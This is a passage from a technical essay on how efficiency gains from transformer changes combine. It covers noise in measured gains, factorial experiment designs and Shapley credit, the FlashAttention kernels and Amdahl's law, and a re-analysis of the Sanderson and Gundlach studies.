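With α = 0.093, an error of 0.01 in the loss corresponds to about 3 percent of compute at a reducible loss of 3.4, the target that Gundlach and colleagues used, and about 8 percent at a reducible loss of 1.4. One advantage of an easy target is that the curve is steeper there, so noise in the loss changes the measured gain less.

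Sengupta measured a spread of 0.0036 between repeated runs of models with a loss of about 3.7, which is equivalent to about 2 percent of compute on the same assumptions. The 2021 comparison of transformer modifications gives a spread of 0.005 for its standard model, but 0.032 for one unusual activation function and 1.15 for another, which suggests that some runs with the second function failed to train. So a variant's noise can't always be estimated from the baseline's.

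The interaction ratio is noisier than any single gain. For four changes, its logarithm is

$$\log c_A+\log c_B+\log c_C+\log c_D-3\log c_0-\log c_{ABCD}$$

The old model's compute enters the ratio once through the combined gain and four times, in the opposite direction, through the separate gains, so its net weight is three. If the errors in the runs are independent and equally large, the error in the logarithm of the ratio is √14, or about 3.7, times the error in one run. Noise of 2 percent per run becomes about 8 percent in the ratio, and noise of 8 percent becomes about 33 percent. Because the old model contributes so much of this error, it should get about three times as many seeds as each of the others. In a remove-one test, the full model takes the old model's place in this calculation.

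It also helps to give every variant the same data in the same order, as Sengupta did, so that luck with the data affects them all alike. Anyone who tests many changes also has to allow for a few looking good by chance. Six of the 19 variants in Zhao and colleagues beat the baseline by more than twice the spread between seeds, but only two still stood out after a correction for the number of tests.

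### Single curves and fitted frontiers

A loss curve from one model size shows only what that size can do, and the best size for a given loss may change with the architecture. The more thorough method is to train each variant at many sizes and find the lowest loss that any size reaches for each amount of compute. These lowest losses form the variant's compute-optimal frontier. The researcher fits a power law to each frontier and measures the gain as the horizontal distance between two variants' fitted lines.

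Gundlach and colleagues measured gains from both fitted frontiers and individual training curves, and the results differed widely. Their modern transformer had a gain of 1.33 over the early one from the frontiers, but 2.7 from the curves. The gain over an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced, was 7.9 from the frontiers and 5.9 from the curves. The frontiers gave the smaller gain in the first comparison and the larger one in the second, so no simple correction would fix the discrepancy. The gains for separate changes come from a single model size of 3.6 million parameters, while the headline combined gains come from the frontiers. A fairer test would measure both in the same way.

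Frontiers are better in principle because each architecture gets its best size, and because dozens of points average out some of the noise. But the fit depends on an assumed floor, although Gundlach and colleagues found that plausible alternatives to 1.9 changed their exponents little. Small errors in a fitted exponent matter more. Their published fits give the reducible loss as 86.2 × C^−0.093 for the modern transformer and 74.9 × C^−0.089 for the early one. Solving both for a reducible loss of 3.4 gives a gain of about 0.98, not 1.33. The difference is probably due to rounding, since a shift of 0.0005 in either exponent, with the coefficient held fixed, changes the gain by about 20 percent. Reports of such fits should include more digits or give the fitted compute at the target loss directly.

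A frontier also has the schedule problem unless its points come from finished runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual optimum, to make sure its curve ran past the frontier. The curves therefore probably touch the frontier in the middle of training. Their modern model lowers its learning rate further by the end of training than their early one does, so measuring mid-training could understate the modern model's advantage.

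### Designs for several changes

With the measurement settled, the remaining choice is which combinations to train. Four changes allow 16.

| Design | Models to train for four changes | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Add-one, plus the full model | 6 | combined gain and add-one product |
| Remove-one, plus the old model | 6 | combined gain and remove-one product |
| Cumulative, in one order | 5 | combined gain, with credit that depends on the order |
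| Add-one and remove-one together | 10 | both products, and a check for interactions among three or more |
| Full factorial | 16 | the gain from every change in every setting |

Add-one tests are suited to checking whether published gains can safely be multiplied, because those gains mostly come from adding one thing to an older model. Remove-one tests suit a developer who wants to know which parts a good model still needs. Removing a part has to mean training a new model without it. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) switches components off in finished models and warns that this isn't equivalent to training without them. The rest of a finished model has adapted to having the component, so switching it off will usually look more harmful than training without it.

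A cumulative chain can't reveal interactions by itself, but adding a second sequence of different models can. *Fourier Transformers for Latent Crystallographic Diffusion and Generative Modeling* (2026) adds five components one at a time and then removes them in reverse order, to avoid training all 32 combinations. If this means removing the latest addition first, it only repeats the same models. Removing the components in the order they were added produces new ones. With four changes, this gives eight different models and measures each change twice, once with the changes that came before it and once with those that came after.

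For most purposes, the ten-model design seems like the best use of compute. It gives both products, and if only pairs of changes interact, multiplying the two should give the square of the combined gain, by the relation in the previous section. If the result differs from that square by more than the noise, it's worth training the other six models.

A full factorial trains every combination, which uses the runs efficiently. Eight of the 16 models have a given change and eight don't, so the average effect of each change uses all 16. If one run has an error of σ, the average effect has an error of σ/2. A single add-one comparison has an error of 1.4σ, and reducing that to σ/2 would take eight runs of each of five models, or 40 in all. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of the same method in medicine, notes that a balanced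 factorial estimates interactions as precisely as main effects. However, the average effect of a change can differ from its gain on the old model. The interaction ratio must still be calculated from the old model, the full model and the four add-one models, unless we assume that interactions among three or more changes are negligible.

The analysis should use the logarithm of compute, because gains multiply when their logarithms add. Many studies analyse the loss instead, which is a slightly different test. If two changes each remove 5 percent of the reducible loss and together remove 10 percent, they don't interact in the loss, but the interaction ratio is 1.03. If they remove 10 percent each and 20 percent together, the ratio is 1.14.

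Sengupta tested five changes with half of a full factorial, running 16 of the 32 combinations. All 16 have an odd number of changes switched on, and they were chosen so that the average effects of single changes and of pairs can be separated from one another. However, the measured interaction between two changes also includes the interaction among the other three, and repeating the runs can't separate them. Statisticians call this aliasing. The old model has no changes switched on, so it isn't among the 16, and calculating an interaction ratio takes extra runs.

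Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, used the same kind of half-factorial to screen depth, width, learning rate, batch size and decay in runs of a few minutes. The results show that very short tests can mislead, since doubling the batch worsened the validation score by 0.185 bits per byte after two minutes of training, but by only 0.082 after five and 0.035 after ten.

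### Sharing out a combined gain

Once the combined gain is known, people want to know how much of it each change deserves. The Shapley value, introduced earlier for two changes, extends to any number. Let v(S) be the logarithm of the gain from a set of changes S. The share of change i, out of n changes, is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of changes in the set. The bracket is what i adds to that set. With four changes the weights are simple. The gain from i on its own counts for a quarter, the average gain when one other change is present counts for a quarter, and so do the averages with two and with three others. Raising e to the power of the share turns it back into a factor (if v uses natural logarithms).

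This method is arguably the fair one. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which uses Shapley values to explain the output of language models, notes that they are the only solution to a set of axioms. These include that the shares add up to the total and that two changes with identical effects get equal credit.

Calculating exact shares for n changes requires training all 2ⁿ models, as *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022) points out. For four changes, that is the full factorial of 16 models. If only pairs of changes interact, the ten-model design is enough, because each change's share is then the geometric mean of its add-one and remove-one gains. In the earlier example of three changes, each had an add-one gain of 2 and a remove-one gain of 1.28, so each share is 1.6, and the three shares multiply to the combined gain of 4.1.

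The shares are limited as a description of history because they average over models that nobody would build, while the real changes arrived in one particular order. They also depend on how we divide up the changes. Counting the formula and the placement of normalisation as two changes instead of one can alter the share of rotary encoding, even though the models are the same.

### What a full factorial costs

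Take four changes, five learning rates and three seeds. That makes 16 × 5 × 3 = 240 runs. A model with 110 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, sees 2.2 billion tokens, and by the 6ND rule one run takes

$$6\times(1.1\times10^{8})\times(2.2\times10^{9})\approx1.45\times10^{18}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

The whole test takes about 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100, a common data-centre processor, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, each run takes about an hour and the whole test about 240 hours, or ten days on one processor. Forty percent may be a little optimistic, because Grigorev got 26 to 36 percent on the similar H200. At 30 percent, the test would take about two weeks.

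This is a realistic size for such work. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) used models with 111 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, to choose the changes for a model more than twenty times larger. With seed noise of 0.0036 at a reducible loss of 1.4, three seeds would measure the interaction ratio to within about 6 percent, which is precise enough to distinguish a ratio of 0.8 from 1, but not 0.95 from 1.

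The researcher can cut the number of runs from 240 to 112 by running all five learning rates with one seed and adding two more seeds only at the best rate. Some of the saved compute could be used to measure a frontier across model sizes. If each model size needs half the compute of the next larger one, all the sizes together need less than twice the compute of the largest, however many there are. The method needs much more compute when there are many changes or the models are large. Ten changes have 1,024 combinations and would need 15,360 runs in the full design. With four changes and 1.2 billion parameters, the full 240 runs would take about 29,000 hours. A well-funded group could manage even that, since Semenov and colleagues used about 30,000 hours to train 2,900 models in a comparison of optimisers.

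At least one study has run a full factorial on language-model components. Akbar (2026), in *ATMA*, trained all 120 combinations of three types of attention (rotary encoding, no positional encoding and a new design called Polar), five kinds of regularisation and three on-off choices, on about a billion tokens each. Adding a recurrent memory, one of the on-off choices, improved Polar's accuracy at retrieving facts from very long texts in all 20 matched comparisons, by 48 points on average. It improved the model without positional encoding by 5 points and did not improve the rotary model. Testing the memory only on a rotary model would have missed the benefit. But Akbar trained each combination only once and chose between them by retrieval accuracy, not by the compute needed to reach a given loss. If the sweep used models of the same size as the final ones, about 378 million parameters, it took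 about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, slightly less than the test estimated above. Nobody appears to have published a full factorial of normalisation, positional encoding and activation function that measures the compute saved.

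## Fused attention kernels: saving time without saving operations

A kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processor. A fused kernel combines several steps, so the intermediate results don't have to travel to the processor's main memory and back. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) fused all of attention into one kernel. It produces the same output as ordinary attention and does slightly more arithmetic, so its gain in FLOPs is about 1×. It still makes training much faster, but savings in time combine by different rules from savings in operations.

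### Why attention was slow

Ordinary code computes attention over N tokens in three steps. It multiplies the queries by the keys and writes the scores to main memory as an N × N table. It reads the scores back, turns them into weights with softmax, and writes the weights to a second N × N table. Then it reads the weights back and multiplies them by the values. With 1,024 tokens, each table has about a million entries. The code makes separate tables for each sequence in the batch and each attention head (one of several attention computations run in parallel in a layer).

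On an A100, the data-centre processor in these tests, main memory moves 1.5 to 2 trillion bytes per second, while the matrix units can do 312 trillion operations. The chip could therefore do roughly 150 to 200 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Softmax needs only a few operations per entry, so the arithmetic units spend most of that step waiting for data. Dao and colleagues measured the difference on the attention of a medium-sized GPT-2, forwards and backwards:

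| | Ordinary attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

Moving 40.3 GB takes 20 to 27 milliseconds at that memory speed, or about half to two thirds of the total time. At full speed, the arithmetic would take at most a few milliseconds. FlashAttention does 13 percent more arithmetic but moves about a ninth of the data and runs 5.7 times as fast.

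### Attention in tiles

On-chip memory is about ten times faster than main memory, but each of the A100's 108 multiprocessors has only 192 kilobytes of it. FlashAttention therefore works through the table in small blocks, or tiles. Softmax makes this difficult because it divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials across the whole row. To prevent overflow, the code first subtracts the row's largest score, which may be in the last tile.

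The solution is to keep a running answer and correct it. For each query, the kernel stores the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the weighted sum of the values (o). When it loads a tile with scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$, it updates all three:

$$m'=\max(m,\,\max_j s_j)\qquad \ell'=e^{m-m'}\ell+\sum_j e^{s_j-m'}\qquad o'=e^{m-m'}o+\sum_j e^{s_j-m'}v_j$$

After the last tile, o/ℓ is the exact output. Suppose one query has scores of 2 and 1 in the first tile and 4 and 3 in the second, and the values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. After the first tile, m is 2, ℓ is 1.37 and o is 17.4. The second tile raises m to 4, so the kernel multiplies the old ℓ and o by e⁻², or 0.135, and adds the new terms. That gives ℓ = 1.55 and o = 47.1, so the output is 30.3, the same as if all four scores were processed at once.

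The backward pass needs the attention weights again. Ordinary code saves them, while FlashAttention saves only a few numbers per query and recomputes the weights tile by tile, which accounts for the extra arithmetic. Recomputing the weights is faster than reading them from main memory, and it makes memory use grow in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

If d is the length of a head's vectors and M is how many numbers fit on the chip, the keys and values fill the chip about Nd/M times. Each time, the kernel reads all Nd numbers in the queries. Memory traffic is therefore proportional to N²d²/M, compared with N² for ordinary attention on long texts. With d = 64 and M = 50,000, d²/M is about 0.08. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of on-chip memory, so later versions had to get most of their additional speed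 in other ways.

### What later versions added

*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reduces the number of operations outside matrix products, since each takes an A100 about 16 times as long as one within a matrix product. For example, it divides by ℓ once at the end, as in the formula above, instead of after every tile. It also splits long sequences among multiprocessors. The original FlashAttention gave each multiprocessor a whole head, which left some idle when the batch was small.

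*FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) is a rewrite of the kernel for the H100, where the exponentials in softmax had come to take a substantial share of the time. The H100 can do 989 trillion matrix operations per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. For heads with vectors of length 128, attention needs 512 matrix operations per exponential, so the exponentials take about half as long as the matrix products. FlashAttention-3 computes the softmax of one tile while the matrix units work on another.

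The newest numbered version, *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026), is for Nvidia's B200. This chip's matrix units are twice as fast as its predecessor's, but its exponential units are no faster, so the exponentials now take as long as the matrix products. *FlashAttention-4* therefore approximates 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials with a polynomial, which other units on the chip can calculate. It also corrects the running answer only when the largest score has risen a lot, and accounts for the skipped corrections at the end.

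| Version | Chip | Speedup on attention alone | Best share of the chip's peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | 2–4× over ordinary code | about 50% |
| 2 (2023) | A100 | about 2× over version 1 | 73% |
| 3 (2024) | H100 | 1.5–2× over version 2 | 75% |
| 4 (2026) | B200 | 1.1–1.3× over Nvidia's own library, cuDNN 9.13 | 71% |

Multiplying the figures in the speedup column together would be a mistake. According to lecture slides by Dao (2026), version 2 reaches 70 percent of peak speed on the A100 but only 35 to 40 percent on the H100. Much of version 3's speedup therefore restored the efficiency that version 2 already had on the older chip. Newer releases of cuDNN have adopted many of version 4's techniques and are about as fast. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) presents a kernel that is 7.3 percent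 faster than version 4 on average, but 1.5 percent slower in the forward pass with the masking that language models use.

### How much training time it saves

The speedup for a whole training run is smaller because attention is only part of the computation. Sanderson and colleagues trained two models based on nanoGPT, a small open-source version of GPT-2. FlashAttention cut the time for 50,000 steps from 106 to 83 minutes for the compact model (about 50 million parameters) and from 484 to 320 minutes for the full one (about 110 million), speedups of 1.28x and 1.51x. The FLOP gains were 1.06x and 1.00x. Since the kernel computes the same function as ordinary attention, the 1.06x is probably noise, and it gives a rough idea of how noisy the study's other gains are.

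Other tests on nanoGPT gave similar results. PyTorch's *Accelerating Large Language Models with Accelerated Transformers* reports that the flash kernel cut the time per batch from about 143 to 113 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.27. Pasqualin and Gschwind had tried a different fused kernel, which cut the time per batch from about 154 to 130 milliseconds.

The speedup depends on the baseline here too. Dao and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 in 2.7 days, compared with 9.5 days for the widely used Hugging Face code and 4.7 days for Nvidia's Megatron-LM, all with the same final quality. That is a speedup of 3.5 times over Hugging Face and 1.7 times over Megatron-LM.

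### How time savings combine

Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step:

$$\text{training time}=\text{steps}\times\text{time per step}$$

If a kernel makes each step s times faster and another change cuts the number of steps by a factor of g, training time falls by a factor of exactly s × g, as long as the kernel doesn't affect the number of steps and the other change doesn't affect the time per step. FlashAttention meets the first condition because it doesn't change what the model learns at each step. In the full nanoGPT model, rotary encoding reached the target loss in 1.35 times fewer steps. Combined with the kernel's speedup of 1.51, that should make training 2.04 times faster and cut the time from 484 minutes to about 237.

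This assumes that rotary encoding adds no time per step. Any fixed overhead would slow fused steps proportionally more, because they are shorter. In the full model, an extra 10 milliseconds would add 1.7 percent to an ordinary step (581 milliseconds) but 2.6 percent to a fused one (384 milliseconds).

Two changes that both shorten the step need a different formula. If a part takes up a share p of the step and becomes s times faster, the whole step speeds up by

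$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

By Amdahl's law, the speedup of a whole step depends on how much of its time the faster part originally took. If attention takes 30 percent of the step and becomes 3 times faster, the step speeds up by 1/(0.7 + 0.1) = 1.25. If instead the feed-forward layers take 50 percent and become 1.5 times faster, the step speeds up by 1/(0.5 + 0.333) = 1.2. With both changes, the step takes 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.333 = 0.633 of its original time, a speedup of 1.58. The product of the separate speedups is only 1.5, so the interaction ratio is 1.58/1.5 = 1.05.

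The ratio is above 1 because each change makes the other part a larger share of what remains. Once attention is faster, the feed-forward layers take 62.5 percent of the step instead of 50, and speeding them up is worth 1.26 instead of 1.2. In general, if the changes save fractions a and b of the original time, and those savings don't overlap,

$$\text{interaction ratio}=\frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{1-a-b}=1+\frac{ab}{1-a-b}$$

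which is always above 1.

A commenter on the forum essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* wrote that optimisations like FlashAttention's threefold speedup of attention are "additive rather than multiplicative". The times saved do add. In the example, one change cuts 20 milliseconds from a 100-millisecond step and the other cuts 16.7. But this makes the combined speedup 1.58, which is larger than the product of the two step speedups (1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5). Adding the percentage speedups (25 and 20) would give 1.45, which is too low. The commenter is right if the point is that we can't multiply the speedups of the parts. Multiplying those (3 × 1.5) gives 4.5, far above the actual 1.58, and even infinitely fast attention would speed up this step by a factor of only 1.43.

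The formula can also estimate attention's original share of training time from the overall saving. FlashAttention cut the full nanoGPT model's training time by 34 percent, so attention's share must have been at least that large. If the kernel made attention three times faster, the share was about half.

### Where the savings overlap

When two changes both speed up attention, they speed up the whole step by less than the product of their separate speedups. Suppose attention takes 30 percent of the step, one change makes it 3 times faster and another makes it 2 times faster. Alone, they speed up the step by 1.25 and 1.18, which multiply to 1.47. Even if they combine perfectly and make attention 6 times faster, the step speeds up by only 1.33, an interaction ratio of 0.91. Dao and colleagues built an approximate version of FlashAttention that skips many of the tiles. It ran attention 2 to 4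 times faster than the exact kernel, but on a set of long-sequence tasks it raised the overall speedup only from 2.4 to 2.8.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the parts run one after another. If exponentials run alongside matrix products that take longer, speeding up the exponentials may save nothing. In version 3, Shah and colleagues sped up the matrix products instead. They used an 8-bit number format, which doubles the speed of the H100's matrix units but not of its exponentials, and got about 1.6 times the speed (from 740 to nearly 1,200 trillion operations per second).

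Shah and colleagues also tested two of version 3's techniques that keep the matrix units busy, removing each in turn. The full kernel took 3.54 milliseconds, compared with 4.02 without one technique and 4.11 without the other. The paper gives no time with both removed. That time would be 4.59 milliseconds if the times saved add and 4.67 if the gains multiply, so the timings would have to be accurate to well under 2 percent to distinguish the two.

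Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves, and it can't exceed 100 percent, so better code can speed up a training run at 40 percent by at most 2.5 times on the same chip. If two optimisations would each speed up that run 1.7 times alone, they can't combine to give 2.9 times. The practical limit is lower than 2.5, because Dao puts well-optimised matrix multiplication at 80 to 90 percent utilisation.

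The same commenter lists the utilisation of large training runs as 30 percent for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46 percent for Google's PaLM in 2022, 55 percent for MegaScale in 2024 and 39 percent for Llama 4 in 2025. These figures show little sign of a trend, although attention kernels improved several times over. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that engineers have to keep optimising just to hold utilisation steady as chips get faster and clusters get larger.

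A kernel that raises utilisation lets the same chips do more operations per hour, so its benefit already appears in the FLOP count of the finished run. Multiplying that count by the kernel's speedup counts the benefit twice.

**Sequence length.** For the comparison of tokens in attention, which the 6ND rule leaves out, Dao adds 12 × layers × width × length operations per token, where width is the length of the model's vectors. A standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so the ratio of attention to everything else is

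$$\frac{\text{length}}{6\times\text{width}}$$

For a width of 2,048, the ratio is one sixth at 2,048 tokens and two thirds at 8,192. Dao's measurements of whole training runs, in trillions of operations per second on each A100, show how much this matters:

| Parameters and text length | Without FlashAttention | Version 1 | Version 2 | Speedup from version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 2k tokens | 142 | 189 | 196 | 1.4 |
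| 1.3 billion, 8k tokens | 72 | 170 | 220 | 3.1 |
| 2.7 billion, 2k tokens | 149 | 189 | 205 | 1.4 |
| 2.7 billion, 8k tokens | 80 | 175 | 225 | 2.8 |

A speedup measured on 8k texts would be about twice too large for a developer who trains on 2k texts.

The kernel also reduces the slowdown from training on longer texts. By Dao's operation count, moving the smaller model from 2k to 8k tokens raises the time per token about 2.8-fold without FlashAttention, but by only about a quarter with version 2. The kernel doesn't affect the loss by itself, but it makes longer texts practical, and those can lower the loss. Dao and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on 4k-token texts in 3.6 days, less time than Megatron-LM took on 1k-token texts, and reached a loss about 0.04 lower.

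Grouped-query attention reduces the number of key-value heads by having each group of query heads share one set of keys and values. It is a milder form of multi-query attention, in which all heads share one set. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) argues that grouped-query attention amplifies FlashAttention's savings because there is less data to move. This is plausible for memory traffic, because FlashAttention removes the traffic from the N × N tables, so the keys and values make up a larger share of what is left.

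Multi-query attention probably has little effect on training time. During training, many queries use each block of keys and values once it is on the chip, and the newest kernels spend their time on work other than loading keys and values. Sanderson and colleagues cite earlier timings of 13.0 microseconds per token for training with multi-query attention and 13.2 without it. The benefit is large when a trained model generates text, because the model has to reread all the stored keys and values for every new token. Multi-query attention cut the time per generated token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds.

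Multi-query attention also affects the number of training steps. In the full nanoGPT model, its gain in steps was 0.93, so if it saved 1.5 percent of the time per step, as in the earlier timings, training would take about 6 percent longer.

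## Experiments that compared the combined saving with the product

Two studies have trained a transformer with several changes at once and compared the compute saved with the product of the separate gains. Sanderson and colleagues added changes to an old model and found a combined gain about 5 percent smaller than the product, a difference small enough to be noise. Gundlach and colleagues removed changes from a new model and found a combined gain less than half the product. Unless poor tuning caused that shortfall, it probably means that each change saves more, not less, when the others are present, because the separate gains were measured with the other changes in place.

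### Adding changes to a plain nanoGPT

Sanderson and colleagues wanted to know whether limits on access to AI chips would stop algorithmic progress, so they looked for improvements that help even small models. They started from a version of nanoGPT without layer normalisation, rotary encoding or FlashAttention. They added each of these alone and then all three together, in a compact model of about 50 million parameters and a full model of about 110 million. They ran every experiment for 50,000 steps and measured gains by comparing the steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss.

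The first version of the paper lists a model with eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers, which works out to about 51 million parameters. It trained on about 262,000 tokens per step. If the later compact runs kept these settings, each used about 13 billion tokens and 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. (An article on the project by Josephson gives the model size as 165 million parameters, which matches neither model.)

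| | Compact model | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm alone | 1.836 | 1.421 |
| Rotary encoding alone | 1.870 | 1.350 |
| FlashAttention alone | 1.063 | 1.000 |
| Product of separate gains | 3.65 | 1.92 |
| Combined gain | 3.483 | 1.800 |
| Interaction ratio | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The changes appear to overlap slightly in the full model but probably not in the compact model. The compact model's measured interaction ratio is below 1 only because of FlashAttention's measured gain of 1.063, which is probably noise, as noted earlier. If we replace that gain with 1, the compact model's product falls to 3.43 and its ratio rises to 1.01. The full model's ratio stays at 0.94 because FlashAttention's measured gain there was already 1.

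If a 6 percent error is typical when comparing two runs, the interaction ratio for the other two changes has an error of about 9 percent, because it depends on four runs. This estimate is rough, since it rests on a single comparison, but an error that large makes a ratio of 0.94 indistinguishable from 1.

The gains also appear to be imprecise, because the published decimals suggest that the researchers recorded the loss infrequently. To three decimals, the compact model's gains for LayerNorm, rotary encoding, FlashAttention and all three together equal 101 divided by 55, 54, 95 and 29 respectively. We would expect this if the researchers recorded the loss every 500 steps, as the first version of the paper reports, and divided one count of readings by another. A run of 50,000 steps has 101 readings, including the one at the start. The full model's gains equal 27 divided by 19, 20, 27 and 15,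 which suggests only about 27 readings, or one every 1,900 steps. If the full model with all three changes had passed the target one reading sooner, its gain would have been 27/14, or 1.93, and the interaction ratio would have been about 1. The separate gains are just as imprecise, so the true ratio could also be lower than 0.94.

Noisy readings may also explain why some variants in the full model's results finish with a lower loss than the baseline but have a gain below 1. By the study's definition, a variant that finishes below the baseline's final loss should have a gain of at least 1, because it must have reached that loss by the end of its run. But loss curves are nearly flat at the end of training, and nanoGPT estimates the validation loss from a random sample of text, so the baseline could dip below a variant's final loss at one reading and rise above it at the next. A gain calculated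 at the dip would favor the baseline, even though the variant finished with the lower loss. The cause could also be a mistake in the table. The gains used here are all at least 1, but the inconsistency is another reason not to read much into a difference of 6 percent.

The first version of the paper reported the opposite interaction. The researchers measured each gain at two targets, the baseline's loss after 25,000 steps and after 50,000. LayerNorm had a gain of 2.24 to 2.35, rotary encoding 1.42 to 1.54 and FlashAttention 0.71 to 0.81. The products of these gains were between 2.37 and 2.79, but the combined gain was 3.03 to 3.14, which gives an interaction ratio between about 1.1 and 1.3. Sanderson and colleagues concluded that there might be "small cooperative effects" between the changes.

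FlashAttention's gain was below 1 because of how the team counted FLOPs. They multiplied the number of steps by the processor's average utilisation, which FlashAttention raised from 11.3 to 15.0 percent. This raised the count per step by a third, although the arithmetic was nearly the same. The error doesn't obviously explain the interaction, because the combined model also contains FlashAttention. If the combined model had the same utilisation as the model with FlashAttention alone, the error cancels when we divide the combined gain by the product. LayerNorm and rotary encoding may also have changed the utilisation, or the runs may have varied. The later version no longer counts compute this way, and its results suggest slight overlap, although it still mentions cooperative effects in its list of limitations. The interaction is probably close to zero, since its sign changed when the same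 team repeated the work.

**Model size affected the combined gain more than the interaction did.** Moving from the compact to the full model cut the gain from 3.48 to 1.80, while the interaction accounted for 5 or 6 percent. LayerNorm and rotary encoding each lost around half of their benefit on a logarithmic scale. Using the compact model's combined gain to predict the full model's would therefore overestimate it by a factor of 1.9. This fits poorly with the paper's description of these changes as "compute-independent", meaning that they help by similar amounts at every scale.

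The paper contrasts them with "compute-dependent" advances, whose main benefits appear only in larger models. The experiments provide little evidence about that class because they include only one member, multi-query attention. Its gain rose from 0.67 in the compact model to 0.93 in the full one, so it did less harm at the larger size. But training loss does not measure the main benefit of multi-query attention, which is more efficient text generation. Its memory saving is also easy to calculate without training a large model.

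The paper's main example of a compute-dependent advance is the transformer. By the paper's own figures, the smaller original transformer matched or beat translation models that had used more than 20 times as much compute. It used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, slightly less than one run of the compact nanoGPT. The transformer's advantage was therefore already large at the smallest scale in these experiments, even if it grew later.

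Sanderson and colleagues also estimated each gain from the papers that introduced the changes, so we can check what multiplying published figures would give. For rotary encoding, they compared a 65-million-parameter model with a 110-million-parameter BERT that had trained for the same number of steps and scored about the same, which gives a gain of 1.7. With a difference of 45 million parameters, the two models probably differ in more than their positional encoding. The researchers estimated a gain of 1.67 for LayerNorm, from how quickly an older type of network converged, and 2 to 4 for FlashAttention, from its speed.

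These three estimates multiply to between 5.7 and 11.4, compared with measured combined gains of 3.48 and 1.80. Almost all of the excess over the compact result comes from treating FlashAttention's speedup as a saving in operations. Without that speedup, the product is 2.8, between the two measured values. So the historian's largest mistake would be mixing units and the next largest would be ignoring model size, while the interaction between the changes would hardly matter.

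### Reverting changes in a modern transformer

Gundlach and colleagues posted their study in November 2025 and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They measured the separate gains on a model with 3.6 million parameters. They trained it on 20 tokens of web text per parameter, in sequences of 128 tokens. Each run takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, about 1/2,500 of the compute used by one of the compact nanoGPT runs.

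The model is so small that the table storing a vector for each token takes up most of its parameters. It uses GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and has one layer for every 16 entries in its vectors, so a model of about this size has vectors of 64 numbers and four layers. The table has about 3.2 million parameters, which leaves roughly a tenth of the total for the attention and feed-forward layers, where most of the tested changes apply.

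To measure a gain, Gundlach and colleagues put one older component back and compared the compute that each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

| Change | Older form | Newer form | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Positional encoding | sinusoidal | rotary | 1.44 |
| Place of normalisation | after each block | before each block | 1.87 |
| Normalisation formula | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
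| Learning-rate schedule | inverse square root | cosine | under 1.05 |

The first four gains multiply to 3.43, the prediction in an earlier version of the paper. The latest version gives 3.55, which implies a gain of about 1.03 for the schedule. On a logarithmic scale, moving the normalisation step accounts for 49 percent of the predicted total.

The gain for rotary encoding is lower than the 70 percent that Gundlach and colleagues quote from Sanderson's team. The 70 percent is an estimate from published papers, while the nanoGPT experiments gave 87 and 35 percent. Gundlach's team expects the benefit to depend on text length, and the text was four times as long in the compact nanoGPT. They also found that papers introducing a method generally report larger gains than later comparisons do.

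For the joint test, they reverted all of these components at once and called the result the Retro Transformer. It keeps several later features, including the AdamW optimiser and GPT-2's tokenizer, so it only approximates the 2017 design. The modern model's gain over it was 1.33, which is 37 percent of the predicted 3.55.

However, the 1.33 comes from fitted frontiers, while the separate gains come from individual training curves. The combined gain measured from training curves, given in a footnote, is the 2.7 mentioned earlier, or 76 percent of the prediction. That is still a shortfall, but a much smaller one than the 1.33 suggests.

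**The comparison with the LSTM.** Gundlach and colleagues report a second test, which starts from an LSTM instead of the Retro Transformer. Here the predicted gain is 21.7 and the measured one 7.9, or 36 percent of the prediction. This looks like independent support for the first result, but it is mostly the same result again. To get the prediction, they multiplied the gains for the separate changes by the gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. The measured gain includes that step too:

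$$\frac{21.7}{3.55}\approx 6.1\qquad\qquad\frac{7.9}{1.33}\approx 5.9$$

The step from the LSTM to a transformer contributes a factor of about 6 to both sides of the comparison, so it cancels and leaves only the original 1.33 against 3.55. A real second test would have to measure that step in two settings, for example with and without one of the later changes.

The footnote uses individual curves and gives the modern transformer a gain of 5.9 over the LSTM. The matching gain over the Retro Transformer is 2.7, so the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer is worth 5.9 / 2.7 = 2.2, and the predicted gain becomes 3.55 × 2.2 = 7.8. The measured gain is again 76 percent of the prediction, because both include the same factor for the LSTM step.

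### The Model T engine and the case for poor tuning

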